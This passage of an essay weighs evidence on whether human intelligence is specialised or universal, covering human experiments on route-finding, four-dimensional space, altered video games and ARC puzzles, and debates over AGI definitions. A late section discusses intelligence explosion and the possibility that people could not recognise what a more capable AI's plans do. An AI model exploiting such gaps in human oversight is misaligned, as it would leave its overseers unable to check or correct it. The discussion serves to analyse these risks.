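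Dry, Lee and colleagues checked this finding much more carefully in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006). They gave each of 40 adults 12 problems, ranging from 10 to 120 points in steps of 10. The participants drew their tours on a screen with a mouse, could undo any line, and had no time limit. After each problem, they learned how far their tour was from the best one a computer could find.

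On the smallest problems, the average tour was a few per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Above 70 points, the excess levelled off at about 11 per cent. That is very good, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours through 120 points, and a random one is roughly seven times as long as the shortest. Performance hadn't begun to collapse at 120 points, though Chollet's claim that people often do no better than random search on very large problems may be true of much larger ones.

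Each extra point added about 1.7 seconds, so a tour of 120 points took around three and a half minutes. To estimate how much of that time went on moving the mouse, Dry and colleagues had five other people trace tours that participants had already drawn. Subtracting the tracing time left about one second of thought per point. Thinking time may have grown slightly faster than the number of points, but a model in which it grew with the square of that number fitted the data far worse.

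People can't be searching through the possible tours at that speed. UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) proposes that they see the points as clusters, find a short path through each cluster and join the paths together. The visual system picks out clusters quickly and without effort. If this is right, the human advantage depends on seeing the points laid out in a picture. Someone given the same problem as a table of distances between 120 cities would have all the necessary information but no clusters to look at.

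General reasoning seems to contribute as well. In *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2008), 101 people solved problems with 30, 60 and 90 points and took standard tests of ability. Their performance correlated with visual and spatial ability, but more strongly with verbal reasoning. In another study, seven-year-olds did well on problems of up to 15 points, apparently by perception alone, while adults also used reasoning to improve their solutions.

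Chronicle and his colleagues suggest that perception is enough for easy tours and that reasoning takes over as tours get harder, which would make people differ more. Their evidence is slight. When 112 students drew tours on paper, the average correlation between a student's errors on two problems was 0.22 for problems with 30 points and 0.26 for those with 40. Still, if verbal reasoning predicts how well people find tours, it's hard to describe tour-finding as a navigation skill separate from other abilities.

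### Finding the longest tour

For the longest tour, Chollet cites a 2011 review by MacGregor and Yun Chu. *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) reports the original experiments. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short tours than long ones. Their long tours were also significantly worse than those produced by the very simple rule of always going to the furthest unvisited point.

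An error of 10 per cent is a much poorer result when looking for long tours than when looking for short ones, because a random tour is already about two thirds as long as the longest one but may be many times as long as the shortest. Suppose many points are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. The distance between two of them averages 0.52, so the legs of a random tour average 0.52 too. No leg can be longer than the distance from its start to the centre plus the distance from the centre to its end. Points are on average 0.38 from the centre, and each point belongs to two legs, so even the longest tour can't average more than about 0.77 per leg.

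The comparison with the furthest-point rule doesn't have this problem, and its result is more damaging. The participants would have done better by following the rule, which is simple enough for a child to apply with a ruler.

Computer science gives mixed evidence on whether people struggle to find the longest tour because it is a harder problem than finding the shortest. *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* shows that a computer can find a longest tour in time proportional to the number of points if it measures distances along a grid, like city streets. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for the shortest tour, even on a grid. But the paper also proves that the longest tour on a sphere belongs to the class of problems for which no fast method is known. Human difficulty doesn't follow computational difficulty in any simple way, and the grid result suggests that people are bad at a problem that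 isn't always hard for computers.

Chronicle and colleagues take their result as a sign of a specific, inherent ability to find short routes. They reason that someone with general spatial intelligence, whether innate or acquired, should be equally good at finding the shortest and longest tours. But a general learner who had spent a lifetime taking shortcuts and never tried to walk as far as possible would also be better at short tours, so the experiments can't distinguish an inborn skill from decades of practice.

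The picture also helps less with long tours. A shortest tour never crosses itself and looks like the outline of a shape, which people can judge at a glance. In a longest tour, many lines cross near the middle, and each new line makes the rest harder to see. By the calculation above, legs that pass close to the centre come nearest to the maximum length, and someone who learned to look for them would probably improve a lot within minutes. So the result shows that people's unaided intuition is tied to short routes, but it is weak evidence that people can't learn to find long ones.

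### Changing the rules for distance

Chollet also says that people perform poorly on certain non-Euclidean tours, in which journeys aren't measured by straight-line distance. How well people do depends on the kind of non-Euclidean tour. Walwyn and Navarro (2010), in *Minimal paths in the city block*, compared ordinary tours with tours measured along a grid, and people were close to optimal in both.

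The grid is a mild change, however, because distance along a grid is never shorter than the straight line and never more than 1.41 times as long. Tours that look short therefore usually are short. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*. They gave half the cities one colour and half another, and counted the distance between cities of different colours as double.

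Doubling the distance between cities of different colors breaks the rule of ordinary space that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose a red city and a blue city are 10 units apart, and another red city lies on the line between them, 1 unit from the blue one. The direct route counts as 20, but stopping at the second red city totals only 11, 9 to reach it and 2 to go on to the blue city. A good tour can therefore look quite wrong.

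People solved 30 such problems with 50 cities each. Their errors ranged from 3 to 32 per cent and varied much more than on ordinary tours. Several participants visited all the cities of one colour and then all those of the other, which took two changes of colour, the fewest possible. Others weighed the penalty for each change, and one of them averaged 22 changes per tour.

When looking stopped working, some participants found a strategy that kept their tours close to the optimum, though others didn't. This suggests that people can find tours by means other than looking. Most studies of this kind give people a single attempt at each problem without feedback, so it is difficult to know whether the people with large errors had reached a limit or just hadn't found a good strategy yet.

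### Space with a fourth dimension

Chollet writes that people are excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and "effectively unable" to handle four or more. He attributes this to brain cells that keep track of position and seem to have evolved for getting around on a surface. He doesn't cite any experiment in which people attempted a four-dimensional task.

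At least two teams had tried it by then. In 2008 the neuroscientists Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano reported an experiment in which people practised moving through a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions. Participants followed a winding corridor to its end and then had to point back to the start, which they could no longer see. Researchers also use this test with animals, including the desert ants of the previous section. After practice, participants could point to the start accurately.

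To point home in four dimensions, a traveller has to keep a running total of the distance moved in each one. Someone who has gone 2 units in the first direction, 3 in the second, 1 in the third and 2 in the fourth has to point back by the same amounts. The straight line home is √(2² + 3² + 1² + 2²), or about 4.2 units long. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary space, with one more term. Turns are harder to keep track of, because each turn takes place within a plane, and the number of independent planes rises from one in two dimensions to three in three dimensions and six in four, which gives the traveller more ways to become disoriented.

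Aflalo and Graziano suggested that the brain may contain general rules for handling spatial information that people can apply to other kinds of space with practice, rather than a built-in map of three-dimensional space. This suggestion conflicts directly with Chollet's explanation. Their result is narrower than the suggestion, because a person could learn to point home without being able to fit four-dimensional shapes together or imagine them from another side.

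In 2009, Michael Ambinder and colleagues used virtual reality to show people line segments in four-dimensional space and asked them to judge the segments' lengths and the angles between them. The participants knew basic geometry but had hardly any experience of the task and received no feedback. They still took account of the fourth dimension as well as the three visible ones. Ambinder and colleagues concluded that the participants were using visual imagery rather than algebra, though the images were primitive and didn't last.

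People are poor at four-dimensional tasks, but some improve with practice or can make simple judgements straight away, so "effectively unable" is too strong. How much they could improve is unknown, because nobody has raised a child with four-dimensional toys or trained adults for the thousands of hours that a good chess player practises.

The interface probably matters more here than in any of the other experiments. The retina is a surface, so an image of a three-dimensional scene loses one dimension, which the brain recovers from shading, movement and differences between the two eyes' images. An image of a four-dimensional scene loses two, and people have no experience of the cues that would help them recover the second. When people fail with a picture of a four-dimensional object, this is therefore partly because of the information missing from the picture. A learner that received all four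 coordinates of every point would not have this problem.

### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues took a task that people find easy and removed the things that made it familiar. The task was a simple video game with platforms, ladders, a key, a door and enemies. Online participants had to finish it as quickly as they could without being told the goal.

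In the original version, this took about two minutes. People presumably guessed that spikes are dangerous, that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. The researchers then made altered versions with the same underlying structure. In some, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, or harmful things looked pleasant. Others disguised which parts of the screen were objects, hid which surfaces would support the player, or made things of the same kind look different.

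Every such change made people slower, and the most general assumptions mattered most. Players did worse when they couldn't tell objects from background, or when similar things no longer looked similar, than when they couldn't recognise a key. When the researchers removed most of the cues together, players took more than 20 minutes on average.

By comparison, a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, needed roughly four million key presses to learn the original game, or more than a day of continuous play. But changing the objects' familiar appearance made hardly any difference to the program, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders to rely on.

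This is very good evidence that people's speed depends on what they already assume. It also fits Chollet's way of measuring priors as the share of a solution that a learner doesn't have to find. But the players took only about ten times as long without the cues, which was still far less time than the algorithm needed with them. Either the players had other assumptions that still applied, or people learn efficiently even when their assumptions fail.

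The altered games left some assumptions intact. The screen still showed a flat space, the left arrow still moved the player left, and the same action in the same place still had the same result. Without even those regularities, people might take much longer than 20 minutes to finish a game. The experiment also measured only how much worse people played without some priors in a single short session. After a week with the strangest version, a player might be as quick as anyone playing the original.

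### Worlds from a random generator

Experiments that remove human content from a game still start with a game designed by people. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) instead used tasks that a computer generated, using a simplified form of the idea behind Legg and Hutter's measure.

Each task was a small world of three to nine cells with random connections between them. Two figures called Good and Evil moved from cell to cell by repeating a random series of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The learner could see everything, including both figures, but had to find out which was which and predict where Good would go. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and someone who moved at random would average 0.

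Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each played seven of these worlds. The worlds allowed 350 steps in total, from 20 in the smallest to 80 in the largest, and took about 20 minutes to play. The interface used coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have revealed its role.

Their opponent was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program. It keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of how good each action is in each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate:

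new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.05 × (reward + 0.35 × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*)

The 0.05 is the learning rate, so each result changes the estimate only a little. The 0.35 is the weight the program gives to the reward it expects later. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2 and deliberately started every estimate at an optimistic 2. If an action brings a neutral reward of 1, its estimate falls to 2 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.35 × 2 − 2), or 1.985. Untried actions still have an estimate of 2, so the program tries one of them the next time it meets the same situation.

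People earned 0.237 per step on average, and Q-learning earned 0.259. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the reported test result implies that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse when the figures' moves were harder to compress, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed these results in 2021 and found that people and Q-learning had similar capability, but that Q-learning was more general because its failures were more concentrated among the complex worlds.

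Q-learning has no built-in concept of an object, an agent or a goal. Even if we count only the positions of the player, Good and Evil, a world of nine cells has 729 possible situations, and the program had only 80 steps to learn about them. If people can't beat it there, they seem to lose most of their advantage once a task has no human content. The ad hoc view predicts this result, which supports the view more directly than the other experiments do.

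Insa-Cabrera and colleagues instead concluded that their test wasn't general enough, because they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. A random generator that favours simple patterns rarely produces worlds where knowledge accumulates or where others react to the player's actions, and they think those are the worlds where intelligence makes a difference. This may be true, but they partly judged the test by whether people won. A believer in the ad hoc view could reply that the researchers rejected a fair test because humans did badly at it.

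More ordinary reasons also call for caution. The researchers chose the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions on worlds of this kind, whereas the people got written instructions. Some participants found the more complex patterns very difficult, but a few dozen steps may be too few to notice a long pattern, let alone use it. Although the symbols were neutral, people still had to see, attend to and remember them, while the program read the contents of the cells directly. A person with a notebook might have written down Good's moves and found where they began to repeat.

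### How to tell a slow learner from a limited one

People do better in these experiments when they can see the structure of a task than when they have to work it out. Their performance rarely falls to the level of chance, but how far it drops varies from person to person and depends a good deal on how the task is displayed. It is unclear whether longer practice would remove most of the deficits or hardly any, because nearly all the participants were beginners who had only minutes or hours of practice.

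A universal learner that started with human priors would produce much the same results, because it would learn quickly where those priors held and slowly where they misled it. An ad hoc learner would also be quick on familiar tasks and slow on strange ones. But the universal learner would eventually catch up on any task that had a learnable pattern, while the ad hoc learner would stop improving on some of them, at a level that another learner with the same experience could exceed.

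A 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins shows one way to choose the tasks fairly. They used eight objects that differed in shape, colour and size, with two options for each. There are 70 ways to divide eight objects into two groups of four, and if we ignore which feature plays which part, these reduce to six types. The experimenters tested all six, so they couldn't favour the ones that suited people. A division by colour alone was the easiest to learn. The hardest was one in which changing any single feature of an object moved it to the other group. People could learn even that one, but with only eight objects they could memorise the answers.

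A larger version would make memorising useless. Suppose 20 lamps are each lit or unlit at random, and a bell rings whenever an odd number of lamps in some hidden set are lit. The learner has to predict the bell. There are 2²⁰ possible sets, about a million, and each example rules out half of the remaining wrong ones on average. After 30 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.001, so the examples are almost always enough to identify the right set. A computer can find it almost instantly by treating the examples as simultaneous equations.

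People would probably find this task extremely hard. If the hidden set contains at least two lamps, no single lamp helps predict the bell, so the natural strategy of looking for one that does will fail. Yet the rule is short and a computer can learn it, so this is the kind of example Chollet needs. It would be better evidence than mental multiplication, which people find hard only because they lack the memory.

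A single puzzle wouldn't show much about whether human intelligence is universal, so researchers would need to generate many tasks by a fixed rule. They would have to keep every task that some program could learn from a reasonable number of examples, even if people failed at it. The ARC benchmarks, by contrast, deliberately use puzzles built on Core Knowledge. Each task should also appear in several forms, such as lights, sounds, positions or numbers, so that difficulty with the presentation isn't mistaken for an inability to learn. Participants would then practise for months, some with pencil and paper and some without.

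Teaching the method to half of the people who got stuck would also help. If that half could then do the task, the others were stuck because they hadn't found the method, which is the kind of limit that matters for the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. If the people who were taught still couldn't do it, however the task was displayed and however much paper they had, the limit would be deeper.

No finite experiment could prove that a person would never improve with more practice. But a low prior alone should delay learning by a predictable amount. In the earlier example, about 30 good observations were enough to overcome even a very low prior. If people still performed at chance on the lamps after thousands of examples, in every form of the task, a low prior would be a poor explanation. It would seem much more likely that they could not form the right hypothesis at all.

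## Whether AI is one problem with a solution or an open-ended pursuit

Chollet thinks AI researchers' work should depend on whether people can learn nearly everything that is learnable in our universe, a question that experiments like the one with the lamps might answer. In his view, if human intelligence is universal, researchers should look for the algorithm behind it, perhaps by copying the brain. If it is ad hoc, they have to choose a range of tasks and build for those. Both inferences rely on assumptions that have little to do with human minds, and several people who agree that humans are specialised have drawn other conclusions.

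### If human intelligence were universal

There could be many universally intelligent algorithms, though Chollet writes as if there were only one. Many methods can sort any list of names alphabetically, for example. Bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbouring names that are in the wrong order, can take about 500 billion comparisons for a million names. Merge sort, which sorts short lists and then combines them, takes about 20 million. Finding one universally intelligent algorithm could likewise leave much better ones to discover.

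AI researchers have had a universal method of prediction since the 1960s, but it didn't finish the field because nobody can use it. With enough data, this method, Solomonoff induction, learns any sequence that has a reasonably short program. It is far less practical than bubble sort, because no computer can run it. The same is true of Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which adds a rule for choosing actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, calls Solomonoff induction "extremely general but utterly intractable" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

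Chollet could answer that the brain's algorithm would be worth far more, since it runs on real hardware and can learn from few examples. That is true, but once speed and efficiency count, the problem no longer has a single solution. Researchers could keep making a universal method faster at some tasks, often by making it slower at others, so they would still have to decide which tasks matter most.

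Chollet is more cautious about copying the brain, saying only that it "could be" the shortest path. The brain is our only example of such a broad ability, which is a good reason to study it, and it has already inspired the neural networks behind today's AI. But natural selection could only produce the brain through small changes that each worked in a living animal. Yudkowsky points out that selection never produced animals with wheels or steel bones, while engineers build cars and skyscrapers. In an essay on superhuman AI, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly notes that flapping wings inspired the inventors of aircraft, but they built machines with propellers and fixed wings (Kelly (2017)).

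The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a more direct example. It learned to play far better than any human in three days of playing against itself, and its design was simpler than that of its predecessor, which had started from a large collection of human games. This shows that the human way of learning a difficult skill isn't always the shortest. It is weak evidence about how to build a machine that learns as broadly as people do, because Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games.

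Kelly also doubts that an algorithm from the brain would work as well on a chip. He argues that computers that can run all the same programs are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, and that what a brain does quickly may be hopelessly slow on other hardware. He even claims that only tissue much like ours could produce humanlike thought. He gives no measurements to support this stronger claim, but even the weaker one makes it uncertain that the brain is the best thing to copy.

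### If human intelligence is ad hoc

Chollet's two options leave out a third, that universal intelligence is possible but human intelligence is ad hoc. AI researchers could then still be looking for a universal algorithm, though they wouldn't find it in the brain. Chollet has to rule this out before he can conclude that AI is an open-ended pursuit because human intelligence is specialised.

He argues that intelligence always has a scope and that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He therefore calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense. But his own definition of universality, which covers every task that something could practically tackle in our universe, also describes a scope. Researchers could choose that enormous scope, though they would have to decide how much each task in it should count. So even if every project needs a scope,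 it doesn't have to be the human one.

Chollet chose the human scope for a practical reason. He says human-relevant tasks are, at this time, the only ones researchers can "meaningfully approach and assess". This is plausible if "human-relevant" means that people care about the result, but false if it means that people can do the task themselves. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein folds into. Nobody can do that by looking at the protein's chemical sequence, but laboratories can check the prediction by determining the shape experimentally.

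"Anthropocentric" is ambiguous in the same way. A field can be anthropocentric because it serves human purposes or because it uses human abilities as its standard. Chollet recommends both, but the view that human intelligence is ad hoc doesn't strongly support either. People would presumably build machines for human purposes even if their own minds were universal, and if human minds are narrow, that is a reason to want machines with different abilities.

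Chollet's programme also has a more definite end point than "open-ended" suggests. He expects researchers to extend AI gradually across the tasks people can handle and to improve its learning until it matches theirs. He writes that understanding how the brain turns experience into skill is "effectively our end goal". That seems to be a problem with a solution, namely an account of how one species learns, which researchers could find whether or not that way of learning is universal. After that, Chollet says, they could build systems that learn more efficiently than people or across a broader scope.

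### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, also think human intelligence is specialised, but they reject Chollet's proposal to measure progress against it. They want AI researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to do useful tasks humans can't. They propose to measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

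They argue that a good definition of the field's goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that existing definitions each fail at least one of these criteria. The table gives one of their examples for each criterion.

| Criterion | Definition that fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | No system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment |
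| Internally consistent | Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks | He calls human intelligence general, but only "in a limited sense" |
| Assessable | OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks |

The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general". A general practitioner doesn't treat every illness, and nobody finds the job title contradictory. Goldfeder and his colleagues expect this reply and say that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because people who think humans are fully general may try only to imitate them. That could happen, but it is a reason to explain the word carefully, as Chollet does. He also says that machines could surpass people.

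Their own goal meets the feasibility criterion because a system only has to be able to learn each task, not master all of them in advance. Someone who wants a machine that can learn anything computable can give the same reply, since that machine could also learn tasks as it encounters them.

Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is also harder to assess than they suggest. Suppose machine A needs 1 hour to learn a new board game and 100 hours to learn a new kind of protein problem, while machine B needs 10 hours for either. If both tasks count equally, A averages 50.5 hours and B is about five times as fast. If board games get 95 per cent of the weight, A averages 5.95 hours and is faster than B. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human domain to those with utility, but they leave "utility" undefined. They say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument, but the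 measurement depends heavily on it, because without a definition nobody can say which machine adapts faster.

Speed alone is also easy to inflate, because an engineer can build most of a skill into a machine before the test. Chollet's definition accounts for this. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition the most similar to theirs, so they could adopt this part of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument for specialisation on limited resources. When engineers train one neural network on several tasks, the tasks sometimes require opposite adjustments to the same parameters, and performance suffers. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a protein specialist such as AlphaFold to beat any system that has to fold both proteins and laundry, unless that system develops specialised parts. This exception weakens much of the argument. Many large models already send each query to a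 specialised subset of their parameters, and if that counts as specialisation, as Goldfeder and colleagues say it does, a single AI could fold both proteins and laundry as long as it had the right parts.

A set of specialists could also come from one learning algorithm, trained separately for each job. The success of specialised systems therefore doesn't show that AI lacks a single solution at the level Chollet was asking about, which is how a system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues do reject the idea of one architecture for everything, arguing that AI would stop evolving once somebody found it. But that consequence isn't evidence that no such architecture exists.

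Chollet and LeCun still define intelligence by how a system handles what is new to it. Around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He had already argued that such models aren't what a machine needs to learn as a child does.

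Chollet still uses the term AGI and looks for signs of it in puzzles that people can solve. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, came out in 2026, he said that the best models scored below 1 per cent and that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

### AGI as something humans lack

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, starts from much the same premise and sets the goal higher than people instead of beside them. His argument runs as follows:

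1. An agent is generally intelligent only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Some agents can learn things that no human can learn efficiently.
3. So humans are not generally intelligent.
4. A true AGI would be able to learn everything people can learn and more, so it would be a superintelligence.

For the second premise, he lists things that specialised programs could already do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting a person's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the retina. He also suggests that a task is beyond people if learning it would take more than 120 years at an average person's processing speed, even if a computer needs only seconds. That is a sensible test of what people can do unaided, although it can't distinguish a missing concept from a lack of time.

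The first premise sets a standard that nothing could meet. For any computable learner, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it always predicts wrongly. Another agent can predict that sequence perfectly by running a copy of the first learner and reversing its answers. So no machine meets Yampolskiy's definition of AGI, and the argument shows only that people, like everything else, fail to meet it.

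Yampolskiy thinks a system could avoid the no free lunch theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. But an algorithm also does the choosing, and the theorem applies to the whole system. He also says his definitions settle the debate about takeoff, or how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. He reasons that if AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, there is no gap between them, so the takeoff is fast. But a definition can't show that, because a machine might still take thirty years to improve from human level to superintelligence. Under his definitions, we just wouldn't call it an AGI until the end of those years.

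A weaker version of Yampolskiy's argument survives these objections. Machines can already find patterns that people can't find unaided, and the ad hoc view gives no reason to think that machines will stay within the human range. Chollet says something similar, but Yampolskiy treats it as a warning.

### What follows for superhuman AI

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it concerns future systems that could outwit people, and critics sometimes object that such systems could not have more general intelligence than people because general intelligence does not exist. Chollet made a similar objection in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being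 an octopus and a human's in being human.

Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI was that generality comes in degrees. He illustrated this with rules for predicting coin tosses. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for one coin and bad for most others. A more general rule, which goes back to Laplace, learns from the tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

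(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If a coin has produced 14 heads in 200 tosses, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 15/202, or about 0.07. But if the tosses have been heads, tails, tails, four times over, the rule gives heads only 5/14, or about 0.36, while a person notices the pattern and is nearly sure that heads comes next. Solomonoff induction would also find patterns that people miss, and would eventually predict the binary digits of π, which look like random tosses to almost everyone.

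People are more general than Laplace's rule in this ranking, but they aren't at the top, and the ranking works only in a world with patterns. Most arguments about superhuman AI depend only on this limited kind of generality. Alignment researchers who stress general intelligence usually compare people with chimpanzees, who are close relatives but can't learn to prove theorems or build space probes. Humans didn't evolve to do either, so something in the human brain must be useful for a great many problems, though the comparison doesn't require it to be useful for all of them.

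Chollet's 2017 essay raises a better objection to this comparison. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities, so some of the difference between people and chimpanzees may lie in what people teach one another. Yudkowsky answers that sight doesn't develop properly without light either, and nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Human children almost always had other people around, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop alone. The brain may therefore still account for most of the gap, but this argument doesn't establish how much is due to culture.

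It is also unclear whether an intelligence explosion requires a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, and that any such ranking is arbitrary. Scott Alexander disagrees in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), saying that the arguments need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. He seems right, because the feedback in the argument depends on one skill, designing AI. If machines rapidly became better at that, the explosion could begin even if nobody could say how their overall intelligence compared with ours.

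Kelly's essay gives the fullest case for being less worried. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that humans occupy one corner of the space of possible minds, and that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He expects machines to beat us at many things, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical machines. Together they outdo the human body at almost everything, but after 200 years of industry no single machine can do all that a body can. The New Atlantis praised him for rejecting the idea that intelligence is a single thing.

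In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten replies that superintelligence could exist even if all this is true, since it only has to outperform us. Playing centre field in baseball takes many separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league player is better than Felten at all of them. One of his readers objected that we know the component skills of baseball much better than those of intelligence. That makes it harder to tell when a machine has overtaken people in every dimension, but it doesn't prevent a machine from doing so.

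A general machine could beat people at many tasks despite trade-offs, because trade-offs apply to a fixed amount of resources. Suppose a person divides 100 units of computing power equally among ten tasks, and a machine divides 1,000 units among the same ten, so the person has 10 units per task and the machine has 100. A specialist machine with 1,000 units for one task would probably beat the general machine at that task, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, but the general machine could still beat the person at all ten. Skill doesn't depend so simply on resources, though, and Kelly may be right that nobody will bother to build such a machine if a collection of specialists is cheaper.

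Human specialisation should make us more or less worried about AI depending on what causes it. Some human limits apply to every finite mind, including a superhuman AI. No machine could learn all the functions of a million nerve fibres, and Kelly notes that even a brilliant mind would have to wait for experiments on living cells. Other limits, such as a small working memory, come from our evolution, and a machine need not share them. The ad hoc view is mainly about this second kind of limit, so it gives more reason for concern than for comfort.

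It also suggests that people could have trouble recognising what a more capable machine was doing. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. They couldn't tell in advance that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Someone checking an AI's plans today could be in the same position, especially if human minds have blind spots that other minds don't.

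Yampolskiy says a machine would only have to surpass people in a few strategic areas to be dangerous. Current systems are very good at some complex tasks and bad at some simple ones. In *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Das reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, speaking at a summit in India in February 2026, thought there might never be a distinct moment when AGI arrives, and that systems could be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise warn that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks impressive abilities elsewhere. If they are right, people who wait for machines to match humans at everything before worrying may wait too long.

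Building only specialists would be safer if dangerous abilities were separate from useful ones. For some tasks they probably are. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need the ability to deceive anyone. But a system that finds flaws in software so that programmers can fix them also does much of an attacker's work. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio was presenting at the summit, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both defenders and criminals.

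## Measuring machines on a human scale or a universal one

A machine's ability to find 77 per cent of the flaws in a set of programs is a skill, and researchers can infer little from it about what else the machine could learn. To measure general intelligence, they need many tasks and a standard of comparison. They can use people as the standard, as Chollet recommends, or try to build a scale that would apply to any possible mind.

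### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. In his formula, each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope. "Value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and "skill" is the level the system has to reach. If only half of the possible courses of training get it there, it receives half the credit.

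Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the further share that training makes available, added up lesson by lesson. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons, another ninety don't count as experience, though they do for a slow learner who still needs them.

Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in training. Chollet imagines a learner that sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true. If the test contains −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails, but a learner that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. The measure also takes into account what the developer built in, so if the system already contains the finished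 solution, the difficulty is close to 0, and so is the score.

Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level. For both, value and skill are set at 1, difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.2. One system learns everything the first time, so its experience is 0.3 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The other needs every lesson three times, which raises its experience to 0.9 and lowers its score to 0.45. By Chollet's measure, the first is more than twice as intelligent, even though both end up equally skilled.

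Nothing in Chollet's formula is specific to humans. An evaluator could use it to rank minds by how quickly they learn the tasks an octopus faces. It becomes a human scale when the evaluator values only tasks relevant to humans. Like Legg and Hutter's universal measure, the formula has the weakness of relying on the lengths of shortest programs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, and they depend on the choice of reference machine, which Chollet assumes is fixed. In practice, he needed a test that would hold priors and experience roughly constant.

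### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. The solver has to construct the whole answer grid, including its size, and gets three attempts.

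Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience. The puzzles use Core Knowledge assumptions about objects, goals, numbers and space, and avoid words and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't build in the answers. He also made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who worked out the program behind computer-generated puzzles might be able to solve them all.

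He admitted that he couldn't say how much generalisation the puzzles required, and that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything else. He also thought the test would be better if it let solvers ask for more examples and measured how much feedback they needed.

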